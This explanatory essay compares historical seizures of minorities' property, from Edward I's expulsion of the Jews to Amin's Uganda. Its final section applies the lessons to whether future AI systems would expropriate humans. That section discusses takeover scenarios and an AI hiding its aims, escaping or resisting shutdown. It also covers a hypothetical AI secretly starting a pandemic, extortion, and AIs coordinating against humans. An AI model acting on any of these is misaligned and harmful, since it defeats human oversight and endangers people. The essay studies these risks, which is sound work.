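They tested this with summer temperatures reconstructed from tree rings and other records, comparing colder and warmer periods within each city. When the previous five years had been a third of a degree colder than usual, the risk of persecution rose by about one percentage point, or nearly half its normal level. Without the expulsions from Spain in 1492 and Portugal in 1497, the rise is half as large. With yearly data and the same controls, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

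Cold weather raised the risk about twice as much in regions with weak states as in those with strong ones. Rules that limited a ruler's power or protected investors made no clear difference. But the measure of state strength is crude, because it depends on how long a region had its own government.

In 1315 the king of France readmitted Jews so that they would lend money and bring him revenue. Several years of disastrous harvests followed. In 1320 a movement of peasants called the Shepherds' Crusade attacked royal castles in the north, then went south and killed Jews in Toulouse, Albi and other cities. Royal officers protected Jews where they could. The historian David Nirenberg argues that the attackers understood that a tax on Jewish lenders was also a tax on the Christians who borrowed from them.

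After about 1600, cold weather no longer raised the risk of persecution, which became much rarer in western Europe. The table shows the number of persecutions per 1,000 years that a Jewish community spent in a city, calculated from Anderson and colleagues' counts.

| Country | Before 1600 | After 1600 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 9.2 | 0.9 |
| Germany | 8.2 | 1.2 |
| Italy | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Poland | 2.9 | 3.0 |

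They attribute much of the improvement to stronger states, which could put down riots and had other sources of revenue, and some of it to better grain markets. They find little sign that hatred of Jews had faded. But part of the improvement may reflect which Jewish communities remained. Spain had 204 persecutions before 1600 and none afterwards, because it no longer had any openly Jewish communities. In France and Germany too, the most hostile cities may have already driven out their Jews, while the rulers who let Jews return were probably those who wanted to keep them.

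### Kings who robbed their lenders

In July 1290 Edward I ordered all the Jews in England, probably two or three thousand people, to leave by November. They could keep their cash and belongings, but the king took their houses and the debts Christians owed them. Their value to the crown had protected them until then, but Edward's father, Henry III, had ruined many by taking more than £70,000 from them over about fifteen years mid-century. Edward banned them from lending at interest in 1275, and by then he could borrow from the Riccardi, a company of Italian bankers.

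Parliament granted Edward a tax in 1290 that raised about £116,000, and historians generally see the expulsion of the Jews as part of what he gave in return. At a discount factor of 0.95, that sum is equivalent to £5,800 a year for ever. Henry had taken less than £5,000 a year from the Jews when they were far richer, so Edward gave up little revenue by expelling them. The exchange looks worse for him if Parliament would have granted most of the tax anyway.

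The economist John Veitch asked in 1986 why medieval rulers robbed some lenders and spared others. A king who robs his lenders loses their future loans, so in Veitch's account he does it when somebody else can replace them. It also helps him to choose a group so distinct that other lenders don't expect the same treatment. By 1290 the English Jews were both replaceable as lenders and distinct in this way.

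When war with France broke out in 1294, the Riccardi couldn't lend Edward what he needed, and he seized their assets in England. He then borrowed from the Frescobaldi of Florence, who must have known about the seizure. They may have lent to him anyway because he could offer bankers the customs duties on English wool.

Philip IV of France robbed three groups of financiers in five years. In July 1306 his officers arrested Jews throughout the kingdom. He then expelled them, sold their property and collected the debts owed to them. In October 1307 he arrested the Templars, an order of religious knights who also acted as bankers and had long looked after the royal treasure. In 1311 he expelled the Italian bankers and seized their property.

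The Templars were Catholics who answered to the pope, and many came from French noble families, so nothing obvious set them apart. Philip set them apart by accusing them of heresy and having them tortured until they confessed. Pope Clement V, who depended heavily on Philip, dissolved the order in 1312 but gave its lands to another order, the Hospitallers. The Hospitallers had to pay the French crown 200,000 livres, but Philip still got only part of what he had seized.

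Veitch's theory fits Philip less well than Edward. Philip robbed one group of lenders after another, including those who might have replaced the earlier ones. His son let the Jews come back only nine years after the expulsion because he needed lenders. Philip had fought expensive wars and was short of silver for his coinage, so he may have cared much more about getting money within the next year than about being able to borrow later.

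### Germany in 1803

The free cities and the states ruled by Catholic bishops had survived in Germany partly because the emperor and the imperial courts protected them. They supported the emperor in return, and the rivalry between Austria and Prussia kept each from taking too much. Some had been taken anyway. For instance, the peace of 1648 gave several bishoprics to secular princes, and France seized the free city of Strasbourg in 1681.

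France then defeated Austria and took all the German land west of the Rhine. A treaty of 1801 promised that princes who had lost land there would receive other land inside the empire. The settlement of February 1803 provided this land by abolishing nearly all the church states and all but six of the free cities, which gave more than three million people new rulers. Compensation was partly a pretext, since Prussia received nearly five times as much territory as it had lost and Baden more than seven times.

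Ordinary citizens kept their houses and shops. The Church lost far more, because the princes also took the estates of bishops and monasteries. They paid pensions to many of the people they displaced. The princes probably targeted bishops and city councils because neither had heirs with a claim to the land or relatives on other thrones who might fight to get it back. Religious hatred does not explain the choice, since Catholic Bavaria was one of the main takers.

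The hereditary princes were also vulnerable. In 1806 Napoleon let his German allies absorb dozens of smaller principalities and two more free cities. The ruler of Hesse-Kassel had gained land in 1803, but Napoleon took his whole country in 1806. The Prince of Orange-Nassau lost the former bishopric of Fulda, which he had received a few years before. Prussia lost about half its territory in 1807, and France had annexed Hamburg, Bremen and Lübeck by 1811. After Napoleon's defeat, Prussia recovered and four of the free cities regained their independence. Bavaria, Baden and Württemberg ended up much larger than before.

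### The Cherokees

The Cherokees had treaties with the United States that guaranteed their land. By the 1820s they also had farms, a written constitution and a newspaper, and some of them owned slaves. Georgia wanted the land for its own farmers, and settlers rushed in after prospectors found gold there at the end of the decade. Andrew Jackson, who favoured moving the tribes west, became president in 1829.

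Georgia extended its laws over the Cherokees and gave away their land by lottery. The Supreme Court held in 1832 that those laws had no force on Cherokee land, but neither Georgia nor President Jackson acted on the ruling. In 1835 a small group of Cherokees sold the land for $5 million without authority from their government. Soldiers drove out most of the remaining Cherokees in 1838, and perhaps 4,000 of about 16,000 people died.

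Assadi thinks this was a mistake even from a selfish point of view. He contrasts it with Thomas Jefferson's policy, which was to get Indians to take up modern farming so that they would need less land and the government could take most of it without harming them. He says this policy was working well for the Cherokees, but Jackson abandoned it out of racism and because he lacked the police to keep settlers off their land.

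Historians have found more continuity between the two presidents. Jefferson's government promised Georgia in 1802 that it would end Indian land claims in the state. The next year Jefferson wrote privately that he would be glad to see Indian leaders run into debt, because they would then sell land to pay. Anthony Wallace argued in *Jefferson and the Indians* (1999) that Jefferson laid much of the groundwork for removal.

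Removal was expensive. The Seminoles of Florida fought it from 1835 to 1842, in a war that cost the United States at least $30 million and killed about 1,500 of its soldiers. The historian Claudio Saunt estimates that the government spent around $75 million on removing the tribes and earned slightly more by selling their land. The Treasury therefore gained very little, while planters and speculators got some of the best cotton land in the world.

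The economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney argued in 1994 that settlers more often bought Indian land when they would have had to fight for it themselves. Once there was a large standing army, taxpayers elsewhere bore most of the cost of taking the land. By this reasoning, Indian removal could leave the country as a whole worse off while greatly benefiting Georgia, which had pushed hardest for it.

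Assadi's claim that removal made later wars worse is plausible but hard to confirm. The Seminoles were resisting their own removal and began fighting before the army drove out the Cherokees. The tribes of the Great Plains fought mainly after settlers had crossed their hunting grounds and the government had broken treaties with them, so they had their own reasons to distrust it.

### Tasmania

Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which a group gained by taking everything. He says the colonists could not negotiate because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with, and that the survivors gradually died out for reasons nobody fully understands.

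Several thousand people lived in Tasmania when the British arrived in 1803. Distance had protected them until then, and the small number of colonists protected them for the next two decades. In the 1820s settlers spread sheep across the best hunting grounds. In the war that followed, colonists killed several hundred Tasmanians, and Tasmanians killed about 200 colonists. In 1830 Governor George Arthur sent more than 2,000 men across the settled districts in a long line to drive the Tasmanians out. The men captured two people, and the operation cost around £30,000.

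Negotiation worked better. George Augustus Robinson, a builder and lay preacher, travelled through the bush with Tasmanian guides and persuaded most of the remaining groups to give themselves up. The historian Henry Reynolds argues that the groups thought they were agreeing to peace terms and would be able to go home. Arthur later said the colony had made a serious mistake by not making a treaty at the start.

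The government sent about 200 Aboriginal Tasmanians to Flinders Island, where most died, largely of influenza, pneumonia and other lung diseases. But thousands of people now trace their descent to Aboriginal women who lived with seal hunters on nearby islands, and to a few other families.

Even so, Assadi is probably right that the settlers profited from the seizure. They got pasture for hundreds of thousands of sheep and gave up almost no trade. It is less clear that they gained more by taking everything than they would have by taking most of it. Robinson also removed the peoples of the rugged west coast, where hardly any colonists wanted to live. The settlers would have lost very little by leaving them there.

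### Asians in Uganda

In August 1972 Idi Amin, the military ruler of Uganda, gave most of the country's Asians 90 days to leave. There were about 80,000 of them, less than one percent of the population, and most had family origins in India. They owned many of the shops, factories and plantations. British rule protected them until 1962. After that, the government had some reason to keep them because they were important to the economy, but it had begun taking shares in large companies before Amin seized power in 1971.

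Idi Amin needed to reward the soldiers who kept him in power in Uganda, and many Africans there resented Asian traders. When he expelled the Asians in 1972, families could leave with little more than £50 in cash. His government gave thousands of their businesses to soldiers and supporters, many of whom sold the stock and could not replace it. By the end of the 1970s, Uganda had almost stopped producing sugar, which had come mainly from two Asian families' estates. Britain took in about 28,000 refugees and cut off aid, but did not use force.

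*Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (Jha 2013) argues that South Asian traders in East Africa were vulnerable because they did business through family and community networks that outsiders could not join, so a small group kept much of the profit. Jha contrasts them with the Ismailis, a Muslim community whose members avoided political bribery and paid for services that their neighbours could use. Any goodwill this won did not protect the Ismailis in Uganda, whom Amin expelled along with the other South Asians.

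### When being useful protects people

Jha's study mainly concerns Hindus and Muslims in India. From about the eighth century to the seventeenth, Muslims dominated trade across the Indian Ocean because pilgrims created a huge market in Mecca. Hindus could not easily copy these trading links or take them by force. Any Muslim could join the trade, so Muslim merchants had to compete with one another, and their Hindu customers shared the benefits.

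Both sides seem to have understood this. The Afghan ruler Mahmud of Ghazni sacked the Hindu temple at Somnath in 1026 and killed many people. Yet in 1262 the authorities of the rebuilt temple gave some of its land to a Muslim merchant from Hormuz, hoping to attract more trade.

Jha found that old trading ports had about a fifth as many Hindu–Muslim riots as otherwise similar towns between 1850 and 1950, and about half as many between 1950 and 1995, although Europeans had ended Muslims' dominance of the trade long before 1850. He credits habits and organisations left over from the trade, such as business groups and charities that helped people of both religions.

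Between 1850 and 1950, 6 of the 59 medieval ports (10 percent) had a riot, compared with about 42 percent of all other towns. The 53 towns that had natural harbours but never became medieval ports are a better comparison, and only 9 of them (17 percent) had a riot. Some of the difference between the ports and other towns may therefore come from living on the coast. Riots are also an imperfect measure of seizure, since a crowd can kill people without taking their property.

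Being useful can also put people in danger. Grosfeld, Sakalli and Zhuravskaya (2020), in *Middleman Minorities and Ethnic Violence*, studied pogroms between 1800 and 1927 in the Pale of Settlement, the western part of the Russian Empire where Jews were allowed to live. They divided the area into squares half a degree on each side and recorded pogroms, harvests and the share of Jews in each occupation. In an average year, a square had a 0.5 percent chance of a pogrom.

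During wars, revolutions and other political turmoil, a local crop failure raised the chance of a pogrom by 2.9 percentage points, and a sharp rise in grain prices raised it by 3.8. In calmer times neither had any effect. Even the famine of 1891, the worst in the empire's history, did not set off a wave of pogroms. When turmoil, crop failure and high prices came together, the chance was about zero where Jews did little of the lending and grain trading, and 12.5 percent where they did all of it.

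Grosfeld and colleagues explain this by how lenders respond when a harvest fails. Suppose a peasant owes 24 and a lender could get 12 at once by taking the peasant's cow. If the lender is 90 percent sure that the peasant will pay in full next year, waiting is worth 21.6 to him, so he waits. If a revolution makes him only 40 percent sure, waiting is worth 9.6, so he takes the cow. Peasants who had relied on Jewish lenders in earlier bad years then turned on them.

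Pogroms did not tend to follow crop failures in calm years or in places where Jews had other occupations, which suggests that peasants did not simply blame Jews for every misfortune. But Jews did not choose their occupations at random, so something else about the places where they became lenders might explain part of the pattern. Grosfeld and colleagues used records of violence before 1800 to check whether Jews had gone into lending mainly where people already hated them, and concluded that this was unlikely.

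The Indian traders and the Russian lenders were both useful to their neighbours. The traders brought business from abroad, and people could expect more of it each year. The lenders' customers owed them money, which protected the lenders until neither side could count on the next year.

### Five conditions for a seizure

Five conditions might make a seizure more likely: the victims are clearly distinct from the takers, somebody else could provide the victims' services, the takers can carry off the wealth, the takers are in urgent need, and no outsider is willing to protect the victims. The table applies these conditions to the seizures and, in the last row, to a group that stayed mostly safe. Several entries are matters of judgement.

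| Group | Clear line | Replaceable services | Movable wealth | Urgent need | No protector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jews in England, 1290 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jews in France, 1306 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Templars, 1307 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Italian bankers in France, 1311 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| German church states and cities, 1803 | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes |
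| Cherokees, 1838 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Tasmanians, to 1834 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Asians in Uganda, 1972 | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Muslim traders in Indian ports, to about 1500 | Yes | No | No | Sometimes | Mostly |

None of the victims had a protector who was both willing and able to fight for them, and a clear line divided nearly all of them from their attackers. But the same was true of most medieval Jewish communities in the years when nobody attacked them. A dividing line and the lack of a protector seem to make a seizure possible without determining when it happens.

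Urgent need helps explain when rulers seized money, since Edward, Philip and Amin all had soldiers or debts to pay. It does not explain the seizures of land, because those takers were not desperate. They acted after the land became more valuable to them, as with cotton in Georgia and wool in Tasmania, or after others could no longer stop them, as when France defeated Austria.

Wealth is safer when takers cannot use it without its owners, and this matters more than whether they can carry it off. A sheep farmer can use a hunting ground as soon as the hunters have gone, and a king can collect a debt owed to a banker. But a soldier who takes over a shop may not know where to buy stock, and a Hindu ruler who robbed a Muslim merchant could not have taken over his connections in Mecca. Amin's seizure shows that this is weak protection against a ruler who does not understand or care what he is destroying.

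A group's skills protect it only while few other people have them. Jha suggests that Spain could expel its Jews in 1492 partly because many other Jews had converted to Christianity and could do the administrative work that rulers had relied on Jews to do.

### Who was next

The precedent argument predicts that a seizure endangers other owners, including those who took part in it. In all these cases other owners later lost property, but the people who had gained from the first seizure were often safe.

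| First seizure | Later victims | Did people who had gained lose later? |
|---|---|---|
| England, 1290 | Italian bankers, then clergy and wool merchants | Some did, for a time |
| France, 1306 | Templars and Italian bankers | Mostly not |
| Germany, 1803 | Smaller princes and the last free cities | Several princes did |
| Cherokee land, 1838 | Other tribes, and later the Cherokees again | No |
| Tasmania, to 1834 | Aboriginal peoples on the Australian mainland | No |
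| Uganda, 1972 | British companies, then many Africans | Many did |

In Georgia and Tasmania, white settlers took land from one people and then from others, while their own titles stayed secure. In 1835, Tasmanian colonists crossed to the Australian mainland and began taking land there too.

In Uganda, the seizures spread beyond Asian-owned businesses within months. Idi Amin seized British companies in December 1972, and over the following years his soldiers robbed and murdered Africans too. Many people who had received Asian businesses lost them when Tanzanian troops and Ugandan exiles overthrew him in 1979.

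The first seizure did not necessarily cause the later ones. Philip still needed money after he had robbed the Jews, and might have gone after the Templars anyway. Amin was a violent ruler before he expelled anyone. But in both countries the first seizure was at least a warning about the ruler, and the people who might have acted on it mostly did nothing or approved.

The German settlement fits the precedent argument best. The empire's laws had protected princes as well as bishops, so the princes weakened their own protection by breaking them. They also removed most of the small states that had supported the emperor. After the empire ended in 1806, a small prince had to rely on Napoleon's favour. But the largest states correctly expected that they could survive without those laws.

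In England, other owners eventually stopped the king. The bishops had welcomed Edward's expulsion of the Jews in 1290, but in 1297 he seized the lands of clergy who refused to pay for his war. He also seized wool from merchants. The great barons, who had armed followers and were used to acting together, refused to serve him abroad. That autumn his government had to promise not to levy such taxes again without the kingdom's consent. No one with comparable power had defended the Jews when he expelled them.

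## Whether AI systems would leave human property alone

Edward I backed down when he faced owners who had armed followers. If AI systems one day do nearly all useful work and control most of the world's weapons, humans will have no comparable power, and the AIs could take whatever people own. Some writers think the same drawbacks to seizure that protect Alaskans would then protect humans.

### Humans as retirees

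Hanson made an early version of this case by comparing humans to retirees abroad. He wrote that retirees look for low prices and safety from thieves, and care much less about the inhabitants' values. He thought people should judge future AIs in the same way. He expected people to live comfortably on their savings if AIs kept the peace among themselves with the same law that protected humans.

Grace doubted this at first but later partly agreed. She describes law as a promise among a very large group to side with anyone a smaller group attacks. She thinks this could work even if many members, such as humans, had no power, as long as enough others shared it. If three AIs together were as powerful as everyone else, they could agree on a robbery much more easily than millions could. She was less sure how much the promise depends on compassion and conformity, which AIs might lack.

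In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Matthew Barnett imagines an AI that wants only to make paperclips. If humans own it and can shut it down, it has good reason to hide its aims and try to escape. But theft isn't worth the risk if it can earn money and buy paperclips legally, because a conviction could stop it from getting any more. Barnett limits the example to an AI of roughly human ability.

Assadi, whose essay dates from the turn of 2026, extends the argument to humans who do no work that AIs want. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. He would give AIs with lasting goals the right to earn wages, make contracts and own land or shares. Human owners would then be safe if four things were true:

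1. There are many AIs, and none is stronger than all the others together.
2. They hold property under the same law as humans.
3. Robbing humans would make other AIs fear for their own property.
4. That fear would cost the robbers more than the property is worth to them.

### One AI or many

An AI that could overpower everyone else would not need allies or have to fear other owners. Assadi accepts that property rights would offer little protection against it, so he has to argue that such an AI is unlikely.

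He focuses on the possibility that AIs rapidly improve their own software. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth model this with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of computers and r is 1.3, each doubling of total research takes about a fifth less time than the one before, so progress speeds up. If r is instead 0.7, each doubling takes nearly a quarter longer, so progress slows down.

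Assadi thinks r is about as likely to have been above 1 recently as below it. But past research benefited from growing supplies of chips and data, which would not have time to grow during a sudden burst of progress. He therefore puts the chance of a runaway improvement in software at 5 to 10 percent, a big adjustment that he bases on judgement rather than calculation.

A single AI could also come to dominate after several have developed slowly and separately. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls it hard to predict whether one AI will dominate. It suggests that several AIs might jointly build a successor to pursue a combination of their goals, or merge to avoid the losses from competing.

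Counting AIs can also be misleading, because a million copies of one system all working towards the same end would behave like a single owner and have no reason to fear each other. Grace's argument holds only if many separate interests share the power.

### AIs that keep their wages

AI systems currently own nothing and belong to the companies that make them. Salib and Goldstein explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety* why this encourages conflict. If an AI shares 40 percent of its owner's goals, the owner would gain by replacing it with one that shares 80 percent. The AI cannot pursue its own goals once the owner has shut it down, so it has a strong reason to resist. The threat of further punishment would hardly deter it, because it already expects to be shut down.

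Filan asked why a company would spend heavily to train an AI that could then keep its wages. Assadi replied that the company could train the AI to want to repay it, or that the law could give the company a share of the AI's earnings. He thinks this would push companies to make AIs that share their goals, since other AIs would not repay the cost of training.

Filan pointed out that a company that could train an AI to hand over its wages could probably also train it to leave people alone. Property rights would then add little to human safety. Assadi agreed that this would be true if the training worked forever, but he expects AIs' values to drift over the generations. He wants a system of property in place before that happens.

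An AI that owns property may still find some crimes worthwhile, even though it has something to lose. Barnett cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that rational enemies go to war because they fail to strike a bargain, not simply because they want different things. A commenter replied with the example of an AI that could double its wealth if its human business partners fell ill and died. The AI can secretly start a pandemic, with a 40 percent chance of getting caught and losing everything. On average, it would end up with 1.2 times its present wealth, so it goes ahead.

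The bargain in this case would be for people to pay the AI not to start the pandemic. The commenter called that extortion and noted that the AI could demand more five minutes later.

Barnett's paperclip maker therefore refrains from stealing only if it is likely to be caught. Human police could catch it while AIs are about as capable as people. Later, other AIs would have to do this, and they would need a reason to.

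### Idle owners and obsolete machines

Filan doubted that robbing humans would give other AIs such a reason. The AIs could adopt the rule that only owners who do useful work are safe, and an AI with a job would have nothing to fear from it.

Assadi answered that an AI would not have a job forever. Suppose there are three generations of AI. The oldest and least capable may go on earning wages after humans have stopped, but newer AIs will eventually replace it too. It will then live on its savings, as humans do, and if it has helped seize the property of those who no longer work, it will have helped set a precedent for seizing its own.

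The sooner an AI expects to retire, the more it would worry that joining a robbery now could lead to its being robbed in retirement. Suppose it has savings of 100 that do not grow, and joining would raise its chance of losing them this way by 30 percentage points. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, that expected loss of 30 is equivalent to losing about 10 today if it expects to retire in ten years, but less than 1 if it expects to retire in forty. The newest AIs, which are probably also the strongest, would worry least because they would expect to retire last.

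Engineers might also upgrade old AIs so that they never had to retire. Assadi asked why engineers couldn't upgrade humans as well. Filan thought this would be harder, because companies can design an AI with upgrades in mind, whereas human brains evolved without any such plan.

Even if the best AIs never became obsolete, Assadi thinks they would hesitate to rob humans, because weaker AIs might become afraid and refuse to work for the same wages. Filan imagined that the best AIs did 60 percent of all work, weaker ones did 40 percent and humans did none. The best AIs could then kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs might blow up the computers first. He also thought that any economy would need small, cheap AIs for simple jobs, so the best AIs would just have to build replacements.

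A strike by weaker AIs would be hard to sustain, as the merchants' boycotts of Bruges were, because each AI that stopped work would make the others' labour more valuable, and some would be tempted to keep working. The best AIs could also quickly make new workers, whereas Bruges could not make new merchants. The strikers would need something like the Hansa, in place before the robbery, to punish strikebreakers.

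### Hens, mice and minds that AIs can read

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs would not regard other AIs that took human property as thieves. If a man takes eggs from his hen, his neighbours do not conclude that he will steal from them. AIs could just as consistently respect each other's property without respecting that of humans.

Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city founded on the rule that mice own most of the property and make all the big decisions by running across a board marked with options, while the human residents are supposed to obey. One can safely predict that the humans would end up with nearly all the power, though not when or how they would revolt. Yudkowsky and Soares think a world in which AIs do everything and humans own everything would be unstable for the same reason.

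Assadi answers such comparisons with an example from Grace. Ants could clean the insides of pipes for people, and the main reason people don't hire them is that ants cannot understand an offer. Humans can, so Assadi expects AIs to include humans in whatever parts of the economy humans can follow. This explains why AIs might trade with humans who have something to sell, but not why they would leave alone humans who have only property.

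Filan objected that pigs seem to understand not wanting to die, and people kill them anyway. Assadi replied that animals do not respect each other's lives, so there is no reciprocity. Filan pointed out that Assadi's argument does not require reciprocity from the weak. In that argument, AIs spare humans because they fear stronger AIs, and people could likewise spare pigs because they fear AIs.

Assadi said that most people had never considered that future AIs might care how humans treated animals, whereas every AI would know that better AIs were coming. He added that this might be a reason for him to become a vegetarian again. But people who work on the dangers of AI have thought about it, and Filan's impression was that most of them still eat meat. They may doubt that future AIs will care how anyone treated pigs. AIs might likewise doubt that their successors will care how they treated humans.

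Unlike humans, the hen and the mice never belonged to a working system of property. Young children and people with severe dementia are a closer comparison, because they can own houses and shares that they could not manage or defend. Trustees look after this property for them, and mostly stay honest because courts punish those who steal. In a world of much cleverer AIs, humans would need AI courts to protect them as reliably, even though the judges would have no human relatives and would never have been children.

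Yudkowsky and Soares also think AIs may be able to trust each other in ways that exclude humans. The AIs might inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that others could easily check their intentions, or jointly build a third AI that both sides trusted. Humans could not join agreements that rely on these methods because they could not tell a trustworthy design from one built to cheat them.

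If an AI could see that its partners would never turn on it, it could safely join them in robbing someone else. Being able to see this would remove much of the fear that the precedent argument relies on.

Assadi replies using bargaining theory, which gives two main reasons why rational parties fail to agree. They may hide what they know because revealing it would weaken their position, and they may be unable to commit to keeping a promise. He expects AIs to suffer from both problems, though less than humans do. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, so an AI may not prove much by revealing its inner workings. If two sides jointly built an enforcer, or "treaty bot", one of them might secretly put a flaw in it.

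These are good reasons to doubt that AIs will coordinate perfectly, but AIs could take human property without perfect coordination. Those with most of the power could agree to divide it and still cheat each other over everything else. The German princes of 1803 distrusted one another and still agreed to take the bishops' land. Several regretted it within a few years, as Assadi would predict, but the bishops did not get their land back.

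### Humans as an obvious target

Grace worried that the difference between humans and AIs could become an obvious dividing line. If each AI expects the others to side against humans, none of them has to recruit allies in secret. They may also expect no further seizures after they take human property, because no equally clear line separates one AI from another. She hoped for a wide range of AIs and human-machine mixtures, with trade and friendship between them. She thought separate laws for humans and AIs would be dangerous.

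Assadi expects humans and AIs to work in the same organisations for a long time, because AIs do not acquire skills in the same order as people. When he wrote, AIs could solve olympiad mathematics problems but struggled to book a flight. He thinks later conflicts may be between groups that each include both humans and AIs. The more suddenly a separate society of powerful AIs appeared, the more he would fear a repeat of Tasmania.

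He also argues that wars of extermination usually have special causes, such as an irrational ideology or the need to maintain a reputation for carrying out threats. Keeping AIs as property could create another cause. He points out that slave revolts have often led to indiscriminate killing. In 1804, for example, Haiti's ruler Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the deaths of all the French people in the country. If AIs had rights, fewer of them would see humans as a single enemy.

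Organisations that include both humans and AIs protect the humans best while the humans contribute something. If an AI's human partners have stopped working, it may lose little by abandoning them. Filan's rule about idle owners would also class nearly every human as idle, without mentioning humans.

A group of AIs could cause less alarm by taking only part of what people own. If it took four fifths and left everyone with a comfortable income, other AIs might see this as a heavy tax rather than the end of property. Assadi told Filan that he expects wars and revolutions to continue and some owners to lose their property in them. He thinks people who deny AIs all rights and later lose a war may end up like the Cherokees, with less than they were promised but still something. So his argument is mainly about total expropriation.

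### The size of the prize

Assadi's comparison with Alaska also leaves out a large difference in scale. Even by his high estimate, Alaska has only about 0.5 percent of American wealth. Humans own nearly all the world's wealth, and would still own most of it when AIs first began to acquire property.

Suppose humans own a share h of all wealth and AIs own the rest. If the AIs seize the human share and divide it in proportion to what each AI already has, each AI's wealth is multiplied by 1/(1 − h). By the formula used earlier for Alaska, an added risk p = g/(W + g) of later losing everything would cancel a taker's gain, and here p equals h. The gain also disappears if the seizure destroys a share h of all wealth.

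| Share of wealth that humans own | Gain for an AI that has $100 | Added risk, or share of all wealth destroyed, that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (like Alaska) | $0.50 | 0.5% |
| 10% | $11 | 10% |
| 50% | $100 | 50% |
| 90% | $900 | 90% |
| 99% | $9,900 | 99% |

If humans owned 90 percent of all wealth and AIs seized it, the AIs would end up five times as rich as before even if the seizure destroyed half of everything. War Communism roughly halved Russian output, so even a collapse on that scale might not deter them.

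The table overstates how much AIs would gain by seizing human wealth, because some of it would be worth little to them. They might have no use for bedrooms, vineyards or shares in a restaurant chain, but they probably would want land, metals, power stations and chip factories. If humans owned 90 percent of all wealth and only half of that were useful to AIs, the AIs would still gain $450 for each $100 they already had.

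Human property becomes less tempting to seize as AIs grow richer. Suppose humans start with 99 percent of total wealth, and their wealth grows by 5 percent a year while AI wealth grows by 20 percent. The human share would fall to 50 percent after about 34 years and to 1 percent after about 69. By then, fear of setting a precedent could plausibly protect humans, as it may protect Alaskans now.

In the early decades people would have to rely on some other protection, such as still being stronger than the AIs. The danger would be greatest if AIs became able to seize property long before they had earned much of their own.

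### AIs that want something from people

Thompson imagines an AI that wants zinc for its paperclips, gives no weight to human welfare, and can either buy the zinc from humans or steal it. He starts with humans who can punish theft and then gradually weakens their position. His argument does not rely on fear of a precedent.

| Situation | What restrains the AI | What it does if restrained |
|---|---|---|
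| Humans can punish it | The punishment costs it more than paying for zinc | Buys the zinc |
| It is too strong to punish but has rivals | Humans can move their production to a rival | Takes a moderate share |
| It rules everyone | Humans will produce less if it takes everything | Taxes them |
| It has only one chance to take | Humans have produced only enough for themselves | Pays in advance for more |

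The threat of punishment deters an AI from stealing only if humans would carry it out. If a theft costs them $50 and punishing it would cost $80, they will not punish it. The AI can foresee this, so it steals.

When the AI has rivals or rules everyone, the result depends on its patience. Let S be what it gets in the year it takes everything, s what it gets in each later year, and T what it could take every year without driving people away or discouraging them. With a discount factor of δ, it takes the moderate share if

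δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

If S is 100, s is 20 and T is 50, the AI's discount factor must be at least 0.625. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it can keep backups and has no natural lifespan. But an AI that expects a newer system to replace it next year might have very little patience, especially if it has no right to keep what it earned.

The last case resembles Leeson's story of the African villages, where villagers with nothing worth stealing could persuade traders to pay in advance. People could do the same with an AI. In Thompson's payoffs, people who are paid in advance do as well as those whose government can punish theft, because the AI pays for everything it gets. This contradicts his statement that humans do worse in each new situation.

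The worst outcome would therefore happen only if punishment, escape and patience all failed at once, but Thompson accepts that other outcomes could still be terrible. For example, a patient AI might enslave people and give them food, health care and education only because this made them more productive.

Humans who live on rent are worse off in this model than those who work. Suppose a piece of land yields 10 a year whoever owns it. An AI can tax the owner 5 a year, or seize the land and collect 10 every year. S and s are then both 10, so the left side of the condition is zero and the right side is 5. The tax is less profitable than seizure however patient the AI is. The owner cannot move the land to a rival AI's territory or threaten to produce less of it.

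*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Salib and Goldstein, also relies on trade. They argue that a peace treaty between humans and AIs would not be enough, because if one side broke it by destroying the other, the victims could not sue. Courts could enforce billions of small contracts, though, and the prospect of many more would make peace worth more than victory. They think a right not to be shut down would be less useful, because it would help AIs only at the expense of humans, who could not credibly promise to keep honouring it.

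They expect human labour to remain valuable for longer than many people think, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can either earn $1,000 an hour designing drugs or inspect ten pipes an hour. Each pipe it inspects costs it $100 in lost earnings, so it gains by paying a person anything less than $100 to inspect the pipe. A person who inspects one pipe an hour could therefore earn nearly $100 an hour, despite being ten times slower than the AI.

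Salib and Goldstein's argument works only while AI labour is scarce. If anyone can run another copy of the AI for $5 an hour, and each copy does ten inspections an hour, nobody will pay a person more than 50 cents for one. That may not cover his food, and AIs might gain more from using the land that grows it than from his work. He would then be protected only if Assadi's argument is right.

### Small risks that add up

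Assadi does not claim that property rights would make people completely safe. He told Filan that his personal guess for the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad was roughly 5 to 10 percent if the world followed his advice, and perhaps twice that otherwise. He thinks much of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that one AI, or a small and well-coordinated group, rapidly overtakes everyone else.

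A small risk can become a large one if it recurs often enough. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson imagined a future economy of "ems", software copies of human brains that run fast enough to live through thousands of years in one human year. He hoped they would leave ordinary people's property alone because both groups would share the same laws and financial systems. In a 2016 exchange on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan objected that even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humanity, the chance over a human year would be about 40 percent, a figure that corresponds to roughly a hundred generations.

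Hanson replied that he had offered only "a reasonable hope" and could say little about what would happen after the first year or two. Caplan's calculation assumes that each generation poses a fresh risk, no matter how many earlier ones left humans alone. But the danger may depend mostly on something that stays the same, such as whether ems can trust each other enough to plan a robbery. If so, many peaceful generations in a row would suggest that later ones will be peaceful too.

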